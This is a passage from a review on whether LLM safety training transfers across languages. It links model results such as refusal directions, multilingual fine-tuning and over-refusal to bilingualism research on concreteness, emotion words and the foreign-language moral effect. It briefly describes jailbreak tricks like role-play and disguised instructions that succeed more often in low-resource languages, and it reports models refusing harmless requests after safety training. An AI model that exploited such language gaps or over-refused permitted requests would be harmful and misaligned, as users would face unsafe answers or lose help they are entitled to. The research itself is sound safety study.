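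Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the reasoning contributed to the model's internal activity while it wrote the answer. The contribution was generally smaller in languages where the model gave harmful answers more often. This is only a correlation, but together with the replacement experiment it suggests that some failures happen when the model turns a judgement into an answer, which corresponds to the decision stage in BIA+.

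To address this, Zhang and colleagues rewarded the models when their reasoning and answers agreed on safety, and changed only the neurons that seemed to connect the two. They report fewer harmful answers than with competing methods, including in languages not used in training. Rewarding only agreement would also reward unsafe reasoning followed by an unsafe answer, so the method presumably depends on the reasoning being safe most of the time.

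Safety training may carry over differently in models that reason in the user's language. Al Sahili (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model of this kind on about 1,000 safety examples with written reasoning. One version learned from the English originals, another from translated requests with English reasoning, and a third from translated requests and translated reasoning. The table gives the average share of safe answers in English, Thai, Spanish, French and Hindi on two tests.

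| Training examples | StrongREJECT | JBB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 57.0% |
| English only | 66.0% | 75.4% |
| Translated requests, English reasoning | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| Translated requests and reasoning | 82.6% | 84.2% |

Most of the improvement over English-only training came from translating the requests. Translating the reasoning, which Al Sahili emphasises, added only one or two points. The translated versions often did better in English too, perhaps because examples in several languages make it harder to learn a rule about English wording, or simply because translation multiplied the number of examples.

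Research on general ability suggests that the language of reasoning matters more. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) reports that a modest amount of training on translated reasoning improved multilingual performance far more than large-scale training in English. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) exchanged written reasoning between languages and found that its quality depended substantially on the language of the prompt. Neither result concerns refusals, and a model can recognise a plainly harmful request in one sentence of reasoning, whereas solving a problem may need good reasoning throughout.

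### Translation, quantity and skill

Poor translation can distort training as well as tests. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* warns that translation can alter or remove the harmful intent of a request, and a model trained on such a request learns to refuse something harmless. Translation errors can't easily explain the RefusEU results, because models wrote those requests directly in each language. But those models may have written worse Latvian than English, which would help explain why Latvian training did poorly even on Latvian requests.

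Differences in the number of examples are a serious problem for comparisons between English-only and multilingual training. In RefusEU, training in all twelve languages used twelve times as many pairs as training in English, so the 70B model's improvement might come from more data rather than more languages. A run with 34,668 English pairs, or with 2,889 pairs spread over twelve languages, could settle this. The comparison between single languages doesn't have this problem, since each run used the same number of pairs. Careful filtering can also make up for having fewer examples. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a Hindi study in which 40,000 carefully filtered examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones.

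General skill in a language probably explains more. After one version of the self-teaching method, Qwen 3 8B still failed on 63.8% of Swahili requests, with 57.1% of answers unusable and only 6.7% unsafe. The model reasoned safely in English and then couldn't write a proper answer in Swahili. Better Swahili would probably have helped more than further safety training.

A model's skill in the training language doesn't fully explain how well safety training carries over. The disabled Llama 8B scored higher on a knowledge test in Portuguese (55.6%) than in Polish (48.7%), but training it in Portuguese left an average of 12.1% harmful answers in the other languages, compared with 8.6% after training in Polish. Similarity between languages isn't a reliable explanation either. Safety training transferred well between Portuguese and Spanish, but training in Italian left 12.4% harmful answers in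 Spanish, more than training in Polish, Czech or Slovenian did.

### What the training costs

A model can reduce harmful answers by refusing nearly everything. In RefusEU, every request in the training data was harmful and every preferred answer was a refusal, so the model saw no examples of when to help. Krasnodębska and colleagues tested knowledge and fluency afterwards but did not measure refusals of harmless requests. When Neuwinger and colleagues retested a RefusEU model, it gave almost no harmful answers in any of ten languages. This could mean that the safety training transferred very well, or that the model refuses too readily in all ten.

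MSafeTemp includes harmless versions of its harmful requests, so it can be used to detect this problem. After training, Olmo refused 19.8% of harmless requests outside English, up from 2.7%, while Apertus refused 6.3%, down from 10.3%. Human raters agreed with only 65% of the harmless labels they checked, so some of these refusals may have been reasonable. DPO helped reduce Olmo's refusals of harmless requests, which had reached 28.4% after training on example answers alone.

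Training can also damage other abilities. On school mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 84.0% to 68.5% after the MSafeTemp training. Qin and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B lost most of its score on the knowledge test when they trained it on example answers, or when they gave the teacher a ready-made refusal to copy. They suggest the model learned a shortcut in the second case. Lemofouet and colleagues also describe an attempt in which copying a stronger model's refusals made jailbreaks succeed up to 16.6 percentage points more often, because some of the refusals were ambiguous.

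In one case, safety training seems to have made a model more harmful in a language that the training included. Olmo's rate of harmful answers in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1% after the MSafeTemp training. Olmo's Amharic may have been too poor for it to give harmful answers before, and the training may have improved its Amharic more than its refusals. Neuwinger and colleagues did not test this explanation.

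A model may also start answering in the wrong language. After English-only training, the RefusEU 8B model's share of answers in the language of the request fell by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. The 70B model answered in the right language almost every time. A refusal in English still withholds the harmful information, but a Slovak speaker may not understand the reason or any offer of help. OpenAI's widely used gpt-oss-20b, the safest of the open models that Krasnodębska and colleagues tested, also almost always refused with the same short English sentence, whatever the language of the request.

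## Concrete, abstract and culture-bound concepts

Most measurements of transfer compare languages and average over many kinds of request, which can hide large differences between concepts. Bilinguals connect some words to their translations much more closely than others. If models do the same, a refusal learned in English might carry over to Swahili for one kind of harm but not for another. Psycholinguists have studied four properties of words that seem to matter: how concrete the meaning is, whether the word resembles its translation, how many translations it has, and how emotional it is.

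### Concrete words and cognates

A concrete word stands for something people can see or touch, so *chair* is concrete and *justice* is abstract. Chairs look much the same in most countries, but people learn what justice is from conversations that differ from place to place. One assumption of the Distributed Feature Model is therefore that concrete words share more features of meaning with their translations than abstract words do. Another is that cognates, which are translations that look or sound alike, share more features than other translations.

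In 1998, Janet van Hell and Annette de Groot tested both ideas with word association, in which people give the first word that a cue brings to mind. Dutch–English bilinguals responded to cues in the cue's language and in their other language. If *dog* prompts *cat* in English and *kat* in Dutch, the two answers are translations, which suggests that they came from one concept. Concrete words and cognates led to such matches more often than abstract words and non-cognates did.

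However, concrete words may prompt more predictable answers. If nearly everyone answers *cat* to *dog*, the answers in two languages will match whether or not the languages share a concept. A fairer baseline would be how often people give the same answer to a cue when they see it twice in one language.

Priming experiments give less consistent results. *Masked Translation Priming With Concreteness of Cross-Script Cognates in Visual Word Recognition* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2022) tested Chinese learners of English on words such as *sofa*, whose Chinese translation, *shāfā*, sounds similar but is written in a different script. A prime appeared for a tenth of a second, followed by a mask and then the target. The table shows how many milliseconds faster people recognised a word after its translation than after an unrelated word.

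| Type of word | From Chinese (L1) to English (L2) | From English (L2) to Chinese (L1) |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete cognates (*sofa*) | 80 | 32 |
| Abstract cognates (*logic*) | 87 | 22 |
| Concrete non-cognates (*pants*) | 67 | 25 |
| Abstract non-cognates (*mood*) | 53 | 18 |

Concrete words had an average advantage of only 3 milliseconds from L1 to L2 and 8 from L2 to L1. The direction of priming mattered far more, with a difference of about 47 milliseconds between the two directions. The largest effect, for abstract cognates, may partly reflect how hard those English words were. After an unrelated prime, people took 701 milliseconds to respond to them and made errors 18% of the time, which left a lot of room for improvement.

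Chen and colleagues also recorded the brain's electrical activity and found effects of concreteness in the N400, a response about 400 milliseconds after a word appears that usually reflects how easily people retrieve its meaning. From English to Chinese, abstract cognates had an advantage over abstract non-cognates much earlier, between 100 and 200 milliseconds. Meaning probably plays little part that early, so a similar sound may help people with abstract words before they fully understand them.

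Timing might explain some of the disagreement between experiments. Chen and colleagues report that Ferré, Sánchez-Casas and colleagues (*Masked translation priming with cognates and noncognates*, 2016) found an effect of concreteness when the target appeared 100 milliseconds after the start of the prime, but not when it appeared after 50. Other researchers found similar priming for concrete and abstract words and concluded that both kinds share the same amount of meaning across languages. Concreteness probably does increase priming, but the effect is small and easy to miss.

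### Words with several translations

Many words have no single equivalent in another language. For example, English speakers commonly translate both *qínggǎn* and *gǎnqíng* as *emotion*. If each Chinese word covers only part of what *emotion* means, neither should activate that whole meaning.

*Number of translations and translation direction in masked translation priming* tests whether having several translations weakens priming. Sixteen bilinguals, eight for each direction, first translated about 310 words with whatever came to mind. The researchers counted a pair as having one translation if everyone gave the same answer in both directions. For each direction of the priming experiment, they then chose 60 pairs with one translation and 60 with several. They controlled for concreteness and frequency, so those properties are unlikely to explain the results.

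The 24 participants in the main experiment spoke English as their first language and Chinese at an intermediate or advanced level. Word pairs with one translation showed priming in both directions, while those with several translations showed it only from English to Chinese.

In terms of features, a Chinese word may activate enough of an English word's meaning to help when the two correspond closely, but too little when the English word has several Chinese translations. However, the experiment had 24 participants and could have missed a small effect, so it is safer to conclude that having several translations weakens priming from L2 to L1 than that it eliminates it. The division between the two groups of words is also rough, because eight people giving one translation each can easily miss a less common one.

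Safety tests usually include only one translation of each request. If a word such as *abuse* has several translations in a language, a model that refuses the request with the tested translation may not refuse it with another.

### Emotion words

Harmful requests often contain unpleasant words, which bilinguals seem to process differently in their second language. In 2012, Yan Jing Wu and Guillaume Thierry recorded the brain waves of Chinese–English bilinguals reading in English. They found the usual sign that English words had activated their Chinese translations for neutral and positive words, but not for negative ones. Live Science's *Brain Represses Bad Words for Bilingual Readers* gives *failure* as an example of a negative word and *aim* as a neutral one.

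The response may be missing because the brain blocks access to L1 when a word is upsetting. *Affective modulation of cross language activation* reports that the response also disappears when an unpleasant picture precedes a pair of English words, but not when a pleasant one does. Because the unpleasantness came from the picture, the cause is less likely to be how bilinguals store negative words. Zhang, Jończyk and colleagues still describe the mechanism as elusive in *Brain potentials reveal how emotion filters native language access*.

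*Cross language semantic affective interaction with evidence from Chinese EFL learners* found nearly the opposite. Emotional words produced priming from L2 to L1, but neutral words did not. Both findings could be right. Wu and Thierry looked for signs that readers had activated a particular Chinese word, whereas the later experiment measured whether a word's meaning or emotional tone helped people process another word. Readers might access a negative English word's meaning without activating its Chinese translation.

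*The embodiment of emotion-label words and emotion-laden words* tested Chinese–English bilinguals on words that name an emotion, such as *sadness*, and words that provoke one without naming it, such as most insults. The bilinguals generally processed emotional words faster or more accurately than neutral ones in both languages. The exception was negative English words that provoke an emotion, to which they had apparently attached less feeling.

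Brain scans suggest something similar for longer texts. *Reading fiction in a foreign language reduces the neural synchronization* reports that when people read frightening passages in L2, a brain area involved in meaning was less closely coordinated with the amygdala, a region involved in fear. Both findings suggest that someone can understand an insult or a threat in a second language without feeling its full emotional force.

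### A bomb and a manipulative message

The concept-type prediction is that safety training carries over better for concrete concepts that are similar across countries than for abstract or culture-bound ones. Suppose one user asks how to build a bomb and another asks for a message to manipulate a former partner into coming back. A bomb works the same way everywhere, and many languages have similar words for it, such as *bomba* in Polish and Turkish and *bomu* in Swahili. What counts as manipulation depends much more on local ideas about families, honour and persuasion.

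Suppose the English version of each request activates ten features linked to refusal. The Swahili version activates nine of them for the bomb but only five for the manipulative message. A model that refuses when at least six are active would refuse to explain the bomb in Swahili but would write the message.

Those numbers apply only if the model is proficient enough in Swahili to activate every shared feature. If it activates only half of them, the bomb request scores 4.5 and the message 2.5, and the model answers both. The difference between the two kinds of harm should therefore be clearest in languages in which the model is proficient and may disappear in its weakest ones, so a test restricted to low-resource languages could easily miss it.

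The experiments on emotion suggest another reason for insults to carry over badly. A model has to infer how hurtful a word is from how people use it and react to it in text. If the model has seen little text in a language, it may learn that a word refers to someone's mother or religion but not that it is deeply offensive. Wu and Thierry's finding is harder to apply to models, because the block they observed seems to depend on the reader's emotional state.

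A serious objection to the prediction is that the concrete object in a request is rarely what makes it harmful. A model should explain how to sharpen a kitchen knife, but refuse if the user wants to hurt someone with it. The intention to hurt someone is as abstract in a request about knives as in one about manipulation. If refusal depends mostly on intention, safety training might carry over equally well for concrete and abstract harms.

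Word frequency could reverse the prediction. Everyday insults are common in online text, while words such as *detonator* are rare, especially in a language with little text. A model may therefore learn a language's insults better than its vocabulary for explosives.

### Which concepts match in a translation model

Mathewson measured how closely individual concepts match across languages in NLLB-200, the translation model with the shared concept level. The score for a concept c is the average cosine similarity between its vectors in every pair of languages:

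C(c) = [2 / N(N − 1)] Σ cos(e(c, ℓ), e(c, ℓ′))

N is the number of languages, here 135, and the sum runs over all pairs of languages ℓ and ℓ′. Mathewson first removed the overall average and the three directions in which the vectors varied most, because these make even unrelated words look similar.

For words in an English sentence, the scores ranged from 0.12 for *louse* to 0.91 for *night*. Mathewson sorted the 101 concepts into eight categories. These categories explained 25.4% of the variation in the scores for words in a sentence and 18.4% for words on their own. Words for people averaged 0.77 and words for natural phenomena 0.72, while pronouns and words such as *this* averaged 0.45. Concrete nouns began to match in earlier layers than abstract words or words with several meanings.

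The categories don't line up well with concreteness, so this is weaker support for the concept-type prediction than it first appears. Body parts are highly concrete, yet they averaged 0.55, almost the same as actions (0.54) and slightly below properties (0.57). The list also contains only basic vocabulary, with no words like *consent*, *insult* or *manipulation*. The lowest-scoring category consists of grammatical words, which differ between languages for reasons other than concreteness. For example, some languages have one word for a "we" that includes the listener and another for a "we" that doesn't.

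A second comparison in the same study hints against the prediction that concrete nouns score higher. Mathewson also tested 60 nouns from outside the basic list, such as *hammer* and *basket*, in 39 languages. Their average score was 0.65, but it fell to 0.63 without eight less tangible nouns, including *anger*, *fear* and *hunger*. Those eight must therefore have averaged between about 0.7 and 0.85, well above the tools and containers. This is only weak evidence, because some of the eight, such as *shadow* and *harvest*, aren't very abstract.

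The number of pieces the model breaks a word into seems to matter more. Nouns from the basic list averaged 1.73 pieces and matched better than the other concrete nouns, which averaged 2.21. The difference in pieces explained the whole advantage. It could not explain the differences between Mathewson's eight categories, which became clearer after correcting for word length and number of pieces.

Similar spelling also helped in some cases. International words such as *coffee*, *radio* and *internet* scored 0.89 before any correction, compared with 0.80 for the basic list, and their spellings overlapped twice as much. Bilinguals have a similar advantage with cognates. But within the basic list, spelling overlap explained only about 1% of the variation, so two languages can match closely on *night* even if their words for it are entirely different.

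### Literal and culturally adapted requests

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, by Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, comes closer to testing culture-bound harm. The researchers translated harmful questions from English into Swahili, Hausa, Amharic and Twi, a language of Ghana. Native speakers corrected these literal translations, then wrote a second version of each question adapted to local culture and usage.

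The researchers compared how three open models processed the two versions. They calculated the refusal direction in English, r(en), and the corresponding difference between harmful and harmless requests in each African language, r(ℓ). They then measured how much of the English signal each language retained:

retained signal = [r(en) · r(ℓ)] / [r(en) · r(en)] × 100%

The dot is the dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds the results. The retained signal is 100% if harmful and harmless requests are as far apart along the English direction as they are in English. It is negative if the harmful requests lie closer to the harmless end than the harmless ones do. Each cell gives the percentage for the literal version, then the adapted one.

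| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 27.3 / 27.7 | −7.4 / −7.7 | −1.1 / −2.3 |
| Twi | 5.8 / 4.9 | 3.7 / 2.4 | 8.6 / 6.6 |
| Hausa | −1.6 / −3.7 | −0.6 / −2.9 | 1.0 / −2.2 |
| Amharic | −7.4 / −7.6 | 2.1 / 1.9 | −1.2 / 0.5 |

Only Swahili in Llama retained more than 10%. Adapting the requests lowered the signal in ten of the twelve cases, by at most about three percentage points.

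These figures are a poor test of the concept-type prediction because most of the signals are already close to zero and have little room to fall. Only Swahili in Llama had a signal large enough to fall much, and there the adapted requests did slightly better. Some of the adaptations were also minor. In one Swahili request for help opening a fake bank account, the adapted version replaced *bandia* ("fake") with *feki*, a word from English with the same meaning. Both versions involve the same harm, which is not specific to East Africa.

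The researchers also report a cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.996 between the literal and adapted differences, and take this as a sign that the model represents the two versions as nearly the same in meaning. But both differences come from subtracting the same average of harmless requests. If all the harmful requests differ from the harmless ones in style or topic, that shared difference will make the two look alike.

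Suppose literal requests differ from the harmless ones by 10 units in style and 1 unit in harm, while adapted requests differ by 10 units in style and only 0.2 in harm. The cosine similarity would still be about 0.997, even though adaptation had removed four fifths of the harm signal. The retained signal is a better metric because it measures only the difference along the English direction.

The choice of harmless requests could also distort that measure. They came from different collections than the harmful ones, and the collections varied by language. The harmless Twi sentences came from a set of English–Twi translations, while the Swahili ones came from a set of instructions for chatbots. The subtraction therefore captures differences between collections as well as harm, and those differences may not be the same in English and Twi. The true signal could be stronger than the table suggests,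 which might help explain why Aziz and colleagues, who ranked harmful against harmless requests in each language, found a detectable signal in most low-resource languages.

Another result from the same study supports this doubt. The researchers trained a classifier on the models' activity in English to recognise harmful requests, then applied it to the African languages. In Mistral, it gave Swahili requests a fairly high probability of being harmful, although the retained signal for Swahili was negative.

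The models' output probabilities are less ambiguous and give no sign that adaptation made refusals rarer. Averaged over models and languages, the probability that a response would start with one of several standard refusals was 1.05% for literal requests and 1.15% for adapted ones. This measure misses refusals in other words or in an unexpected language, and the models sometimes produced gibberish.

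A small additional set in Twi drew on English prompts from local communities. The models tended to respond more leniently or less consistently to culturally familiar prompts than to the standard ones. The researchers think the set is too small for firm conclusions, but such prompts test culture-bound harm better than rewordings of American questions do.

### Refusals by type of harm

*Lost in Translation* (Shukla, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of harmful request in English and five Indian languages. Half of the 280 requests used tricks such as role-play or disguised instructions, and the other half described harms such as fraud or hate speech more directly. On average, three open models gave harmful answers to 4.7% of requests in English, 6.1% in Hindi and about 22% in Gujarati.

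Shukla and colleagues conclude that protection against tricks weakens more in translation than protection against direct requests, because models share concepts such as violence between languages but have trouble with unfamiliar sentence structures. If they are right, this fits the shared-meaning prediction. But they don't report separate rates for tricks and direct requests, and they acknowledge that the direct requests accounted for few of the harmful answers or refusals. Most of the direct requests led to invented or irrelevant replies. These requests came from a benchmark for models that process images as well as text, so some may have made little sense on their own.

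One model, asked in Kannada for a convincing email to steal passwords, replied with facts about the state of Karnataka. If models misunderstand abstract requests more often than concrete ones, such replies could make models look safer on abstract harms in languages they handle poorly.

The division between tricks and direct requests also differs from the one between abstract and concrete harms, since tricks and direct requests both include violence and fraud. None of the three model studies in this section directly tests whether refusals of concrete harms carry over better. Mathewson used no harmful requests, and the other two studies did not sort theirs by concreteness.

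Such a test would need requests about concrete and abstract harms that are equally serious, long and easy for the model to understand in each language. Developers probably give models more training on weapons than on insults, so a model may refuse weapons requests more often in every language. The test should therefore compare how much the refusal rate for each kind of harm drops from English to another language.

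Existing data could provide a first answer. RefusEU sorts its requests by category of harm. In their study of commercial models, Zhang, Patel and colleagues have already estimated τ, the extra difficulty that a language adds to a given request. If native speakers rated those requests for concreteness, researchers could check whether τ is higher for abstract requests after accounting for translation errors and misunderstanding.

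## Moral judgement and honesty in a second language

People can fully understand a question in a second language and still answer it differently than they would in their first. Psychologists first described this foreign-language effect in 2012 for decisions about risk, and have since studied it mostly with moral dilemmas. If something similar happens in language models, a model could detect harm in Swahili as reliably as in English but give it less weight.

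### Pushing a man off a footbridge

*Your Morals Depend on Language* (Costa, Foucart and colleagues, 2014) used two well-known dilemmas. In the footbridge dilemma, a small train is heading for five people, and the reader can save them only by pushing a heavy man off a bridge onto the track, which will stop the train but kill him. In the switch dilemma, pulling a switch sends the train onto another track, where it will kill one man instead of five. The numbers are the same, but most people would pull the switch and few would push the man. Philosophers call sacrificing the one person utilitarian, because the choice depends on the outcome, and refusing to do so deontological, because it follows a rule such as "do not kill".

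In the first experiment, 317 people in the United States, South Korea, France and Israel read the footbridge dilemma, either in their native language or in one they had usually started learning in their teens. Overall, 20% of those who read it in their native language said they would push the man, compared with 33% of those who read it in the foreign one. The share rose least in South Korea, from 0% to 7.5%, and most in Israel, from 10% to 75%, though the Israeli group had only 18 people.

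The second experiment tested 725 students, who were either native Spanish speakers who had learned English or native English speakers who had learned Spanish. The table gives the percentage who would sacrifice one person to save five.

| Dilemma and group | Native language | Foreign language |
|---|---|---|
| Footbridge, native Spanish speakers | 19 | 47 |
| Footbridge, native English speakers | 18 | 40 |
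| Footbridge, everyone | 18 | 44 |
| Switch, everyone | 81 | 80 |

English speakers were more willing to push the man when using Spanish, and Spanish speakers were more willing when using English, so the cause can't be a cultural association of either language. Confusion is also an unlikely cause. If random answers alone had raised the footbridge figure from 18% to 44%, about four in five people would have been answering at random, and the switch figure would have fallen from 81% to about 56%. The switch figure hardly changed.

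In the second experiment, everyone in a classroom used the same language, but the statistical tests treated the students as independent. Some of the difference between the language groups could therefore come from differences between classes. The first experiment assigned people to languages individually and found an effect half as large.

### Weaker feelings, slower thinking or fainter rules

Costa and colleagues attribute the effect to emotion. The thought of pushing someone to his death is upsetting, but people generally react less strongly to upsetting language when it is foreign, so more of them choose to save the five.

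Another explanation is that using a foreign language makes people reason more slowly and carefully. Some of the students also tried three logic puzzles, and 60% of those using a foreign language solved at least one, compared with 47% of those using their native one. But the foreign language raised the share willing to push by 27 percentage points even among students who solved none, so better reasoning doesn't seem to be the cause. There is also evidence that giving people something else to think about makes them less utilitarian, and the effort of using a foreign language might be expected to do the same.

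Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, proposed a third explanation, that a foreign language makes moral and social rules harder to bring to mind. Children learn many of these rules as prohibitions of particular acts ("Don't throw paper on the floor!"), nearly always in their native language. Memories are easier to recall in the language they were formed in, so a dilemma in a foreign language may bring fewer of these prohibitions to mind. There is a familiar rule against pushing people but none against pulling switches, which would explain why language affects judgements only in the footbridge dilemma.

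Geipel and colleagues first repeated the basic result with Italian students. When asked in Italian, 13% would push the man, compared with 40% when asked in English or German. They then tested the emotion account on 152 Chinese students, who also rated how upset, worried and sad each dilemma made them. Using English lowered distress from 5.4 to 4.9 on a seven-point scale. The drop was about the same for both dilemmas, but only judgements of the footbridge dilemma changed. The switch dilemma was also more distressing than the footbridge dilemma.

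Geipel and colleagues next checked whether students who felt less distress were the ones who judged pushing more acceptable. English raised the acceptability of pushing by 1.41 points on a seven-point scale, and adjusting for distress reduced that only to 1.40. They therefore rejected the emotion account. Their evidence is good but not conclusive, because the students rated their feelings after making the judgement, and a flash of revulsion might not show up in such ratings.

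A third study, of 72 German speakers, added two dilemmas. In one, a person short of money finds a rich stranger's wallet and considers keeping the cash. In the other, a parent must either smother a crying baby or let enemy soldiers find and kill everyone in hiding, including the baby. The table gives average ratings from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory).

| Dilemma | German (native) | English (foreign) | Difference |
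|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge | 1.53 | 2.04 | 0.51 |
| Lost wallet | 1.90 | 2.42 | 0.52 |
| Crying baby | 2.18 | 2.63 | 0.45 (not significant) |
| Switch | 3.67 | 3.87 | 0.20 (not significant) |

The wallet result fits the norm account well. Keeping the money breaks a rule and helps nobody else, so greater concern for the common good seems unlikely to make it more acceptable. Keeping the money is also much less upsetting than killing someone.

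Geipel and colleagues overstate the contrast between the wallet and baby dilemmas, however. The difference between languages was almost as large for the baby as for the wallet, yet they suggest that language had no effect on the baby dilemma because the baby would die anyway. A statistical test found no sign that the effect of language varied among the four dilemmas. The study shows that the effect extends beyond violent acts, but the study is too small to show which dilemmas are exempt.

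Emotion may still play some part. Nebrija University's *How speaking in a second language directly affects your moral judgement*, a summary of its own researchers' work, reports that people gave more rule-based answers when the question used an emotionally charged verb such as "kill" instead of "push", but only in their first language. The norm account could also explain this, since the rule itself uses the word "kill".

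### A shrinking effect

Later research has mostly confirmed the effect for dilemmas like the footbridge, but at a much smaller size. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables*, combined 46 samples with 9,672 people and found an average effect of 0.32 standard deviations for dilemmas involving direct personal harm. By a standard conversion, that would raise the share willing to push from 18% to about 28%, well short of the 44% in the second experiment by Costa and colleagues. Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, cite another meta-analysis that also found the effect only in dilemmas involving direct contact with the victim, where it was very small.

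Zhu and colleagues found no reliable effect on judgements of everyday moral situations. This fits poorly with the norm account, which predicts an effect whenever people judge a broken rule. Geipel and colleagues cite an experiment in which people condemned queue-jumping and exam cheating less in a foreign language, but the pooled results suggest that such findings are atypical.

It is also unclear how much proficiency matters. Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura (2022), in *Not all bilinguals are the same*, found a weaker effect in more proficient speakers, and *Bilinguals on the footbridge* (2024), a review of 57 studies, reports the same for dilemmas about personal harm. But Circi and Russo (2021), in *The foreign language effect on decision-making*, found that the similarity of the two languages made a difference and proficiency did not. Stankovic and colleagues suspect that the effect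 is weaker in proficient speakers because they are more emotionally attached to the language, and doubt that comprehension is the reason. But Kirova, Tang and Conway (2023), in *Are people really less moral in their foreign language?*, report that comprehension mattered in Russian speakers of English.

A single yes-or-no dilemma can't show whether people care less about rules or more about outcomes. Peressotti, Pianezzola and colleagues (2024), in *Foreign and Regional Languages Make You Less Deontological*, separated the two by pairing dilemmas. In one pair, a police officer considers torturing a suspect to find hidden bombs. In one version the bombs would injure people, and in the other they would only spray paint. Two scores follow from how often a person rejects the harmful act:

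U = p(reject | small benefit) − p(reject | large benefit)

D = p(reject | large benefit) / (1 − U)

U measures how much a person responds to consequences, and D measures how much they reject harm regardless of consequences. If someone rejects harm in 80% of the small-benefit cases and 50% of the large-benefit ones, their U is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and their D is 0.5/(1 − 0.3), or about 0.71.

Peressotti and colleagues tested 310 Italians who knew English and 298 who spoke Venetian, a regional language of north-eastern Italy. D was 0.74 in Italian and 0.69 in English for the first group, and 0.77 in Italian and 0.70 in Venetian for the second. U did not change reliably. Using English or Venetian therefore seems to weaken people's adherence to rules without making them care more about outcomes, and the effect was larger in less proficient speakers. The drop in D was too small to show up in the yes-or-no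 answers to the large-benefit dilemmas.

The Venetian result is a problem for the emotion account. About three quarters of the Venetian speakers had learned the language before age five, and earlier work found that it stirs emotions as strongly as Italian does. Peressotti and colleagues suggest the common factor is that neither English nor Venetian is used where Italians form their public morality, such as in schools, churches and the media.

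That account also concerns access to norms, and like the one Geipel and colleagues gave, it ties rules to the language in which people learned them. The two accounts differ on when or where people learn the rules that matter. If the important norms came from parents scolding small children, people who grew up speaking Venetian at home should recall them easily in Venetian.

Gawronski and Ng doubt that D measures respect for rules at all. The rule in these dilemmas always forbids acting, so a person who simply prefers to do nothing also gets a high D. They favour a model that adds dilemmas in which a rule requires action, such as getting a patient to treatment. Across five studies with that model, using a foreign language had no detectable effect on sensitivity to norms, sensitivity to consequences or the preference for inaction. The correlation between foreign-language use and sensitivity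 to norms was −0.05, and the margin of error allows for a modest weakening of that sensitivity but not a large one.

The most recent test found no effect of using a foreign language on moral choices. Hu, Martín-Luengo and Navarrete (2026), in *The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions*, set out their predictions and analyses in advance, then tested Americans who had grown up with English and spoke fluent Spanish. In the first study, 150 people answered 24 dilemmas, and those using Spanish were no more utilitarian. They took longer, felt less sure of their answers and changed their minds more often, so slower and more hesitant thinking doesn't seem to be enough to make people's choices more utilitarian.

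Hu and colleagues used the paired dilemmas in a second study of 121 people. D was 0.05 lower in Spanish, which was not statistically significant, but Peressotti and colleagues found about the same difference in English with a much larger sample. Both results are therefore consistent with the same small effect. Hu and colleagues list other null and reversed results, and suspect that journals have favoured positive ones.

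### Lying about a die

Judging an imaginary act differs from doing something dishonest for money. To study this kind of dishonesty, researchers often ask people to roll a die in private and pay them according to the number they report. Nobody can tell whether a particular person lied, but researchers can compare a group's reports with how often each number should come up by chance.

Suppose 60 people roll and a five pays best. About ten should roll a five. If 25 people report one, about 15 of the other 50 have probably lied, or 30%. In general:

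share who lied = (share reporting a five − 1/6) / (5/6)

This assumes that everyone who lies claims the best-paid number.

Yang, Li and Li (2021), in *Foreign Language Effect on Dishonesty*, gave this task to 106 Chinese students, 49 in Chinese and 57 in English. Students who reported a six earned nothing, so they were almost certainly honest.

| Number reported | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
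| Payment in points | 30 | 60 | 90 | 120 | 150 | 0 |
| Chinese (% of reports) | 14.3 | 8.2 | 16.3 | 20.4 | 40.8 | 0 |
| English (% of reports) | 15.8 | 15.8 | 14.0 | 21.1 | 10.5 | 22.8 |

The formula above implies that about 29% of the students using Chinese who had not rolled a five claimed one. None of the 49 reported a six, which would happen by chance in about one of every 7,600 groups of that size. The students using English seem to have reported their rolls honestly.

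The students using English also seem to have been unlucky. They earned 68 points on average, when honest reports should earn 75, and this exaggerates the difference between the languages. The stakes were tiny as well, since a five paid only 2.25 yuan.

In a second experiment, 87 students each sent messages telling another person which of two options would pay that person more. A false message earned the sender more money. Students lied in 49% or 50% of rounds in English and in 53% or 56% in Chinese (the paper gives two slightly different sets of figures). This is much weaker evidence than the die rolls, because the main analysis treated each student's 12 decisions as if they came from different people, and a student who chose messages at random would also have lied half the time.

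Yang and colleagues compare two explanations of how a foreign language affects lying. People should lie more in a foreign language if it dulls guilt, but less if lying takes mental effort and using the language leaves less of it for lying. Their results favour the second explanation, and students with weaker English lied less often than those with stronger English (43% against 51%).

Results from other experiments differ on whether people lie more or less in a foreign language. Yang and colleagues describe a study by Bereby-Meyer and colleagues that also found less lying about dice rolls in a foreign language. But Alempaki and colleagues found no difference when people could exaggerate how well they had done at a task. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Does second language decrease cyber deception?*, cite a study in which people told more selfish lies and fewer kind ones in a foreign language.

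Zhang and Wang suggest that the effect depends on the kind of lie and the kind of norm. They tested this by having Chinese speakers judge stories about lying online. In their first experiment, English made selfish lies more acceptable. In their third, English made people less willing to tell selfish lies when asked how they themselves should behave, but had no significant effect when they were asked what others do. Zhang and Wang had expected English to matter for the question about others instead, so their framework is better for describing the mixed results than for predicting them.

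### What carries over to a model

Some of these explanations have no clear counterpart in a language model. The clearest example is felt emotion, since no one has shown that a model feels revulsion at pushing someone or guilt about a lie. A model may lack information about how upsetting a word is in a language it has seen little of, but this is different from having a weaker feeling. Mental effort is also a poor match, because a model performs much the same computation for each token in any language, so lying in Swahili doesn't leave it with less spare capacity.

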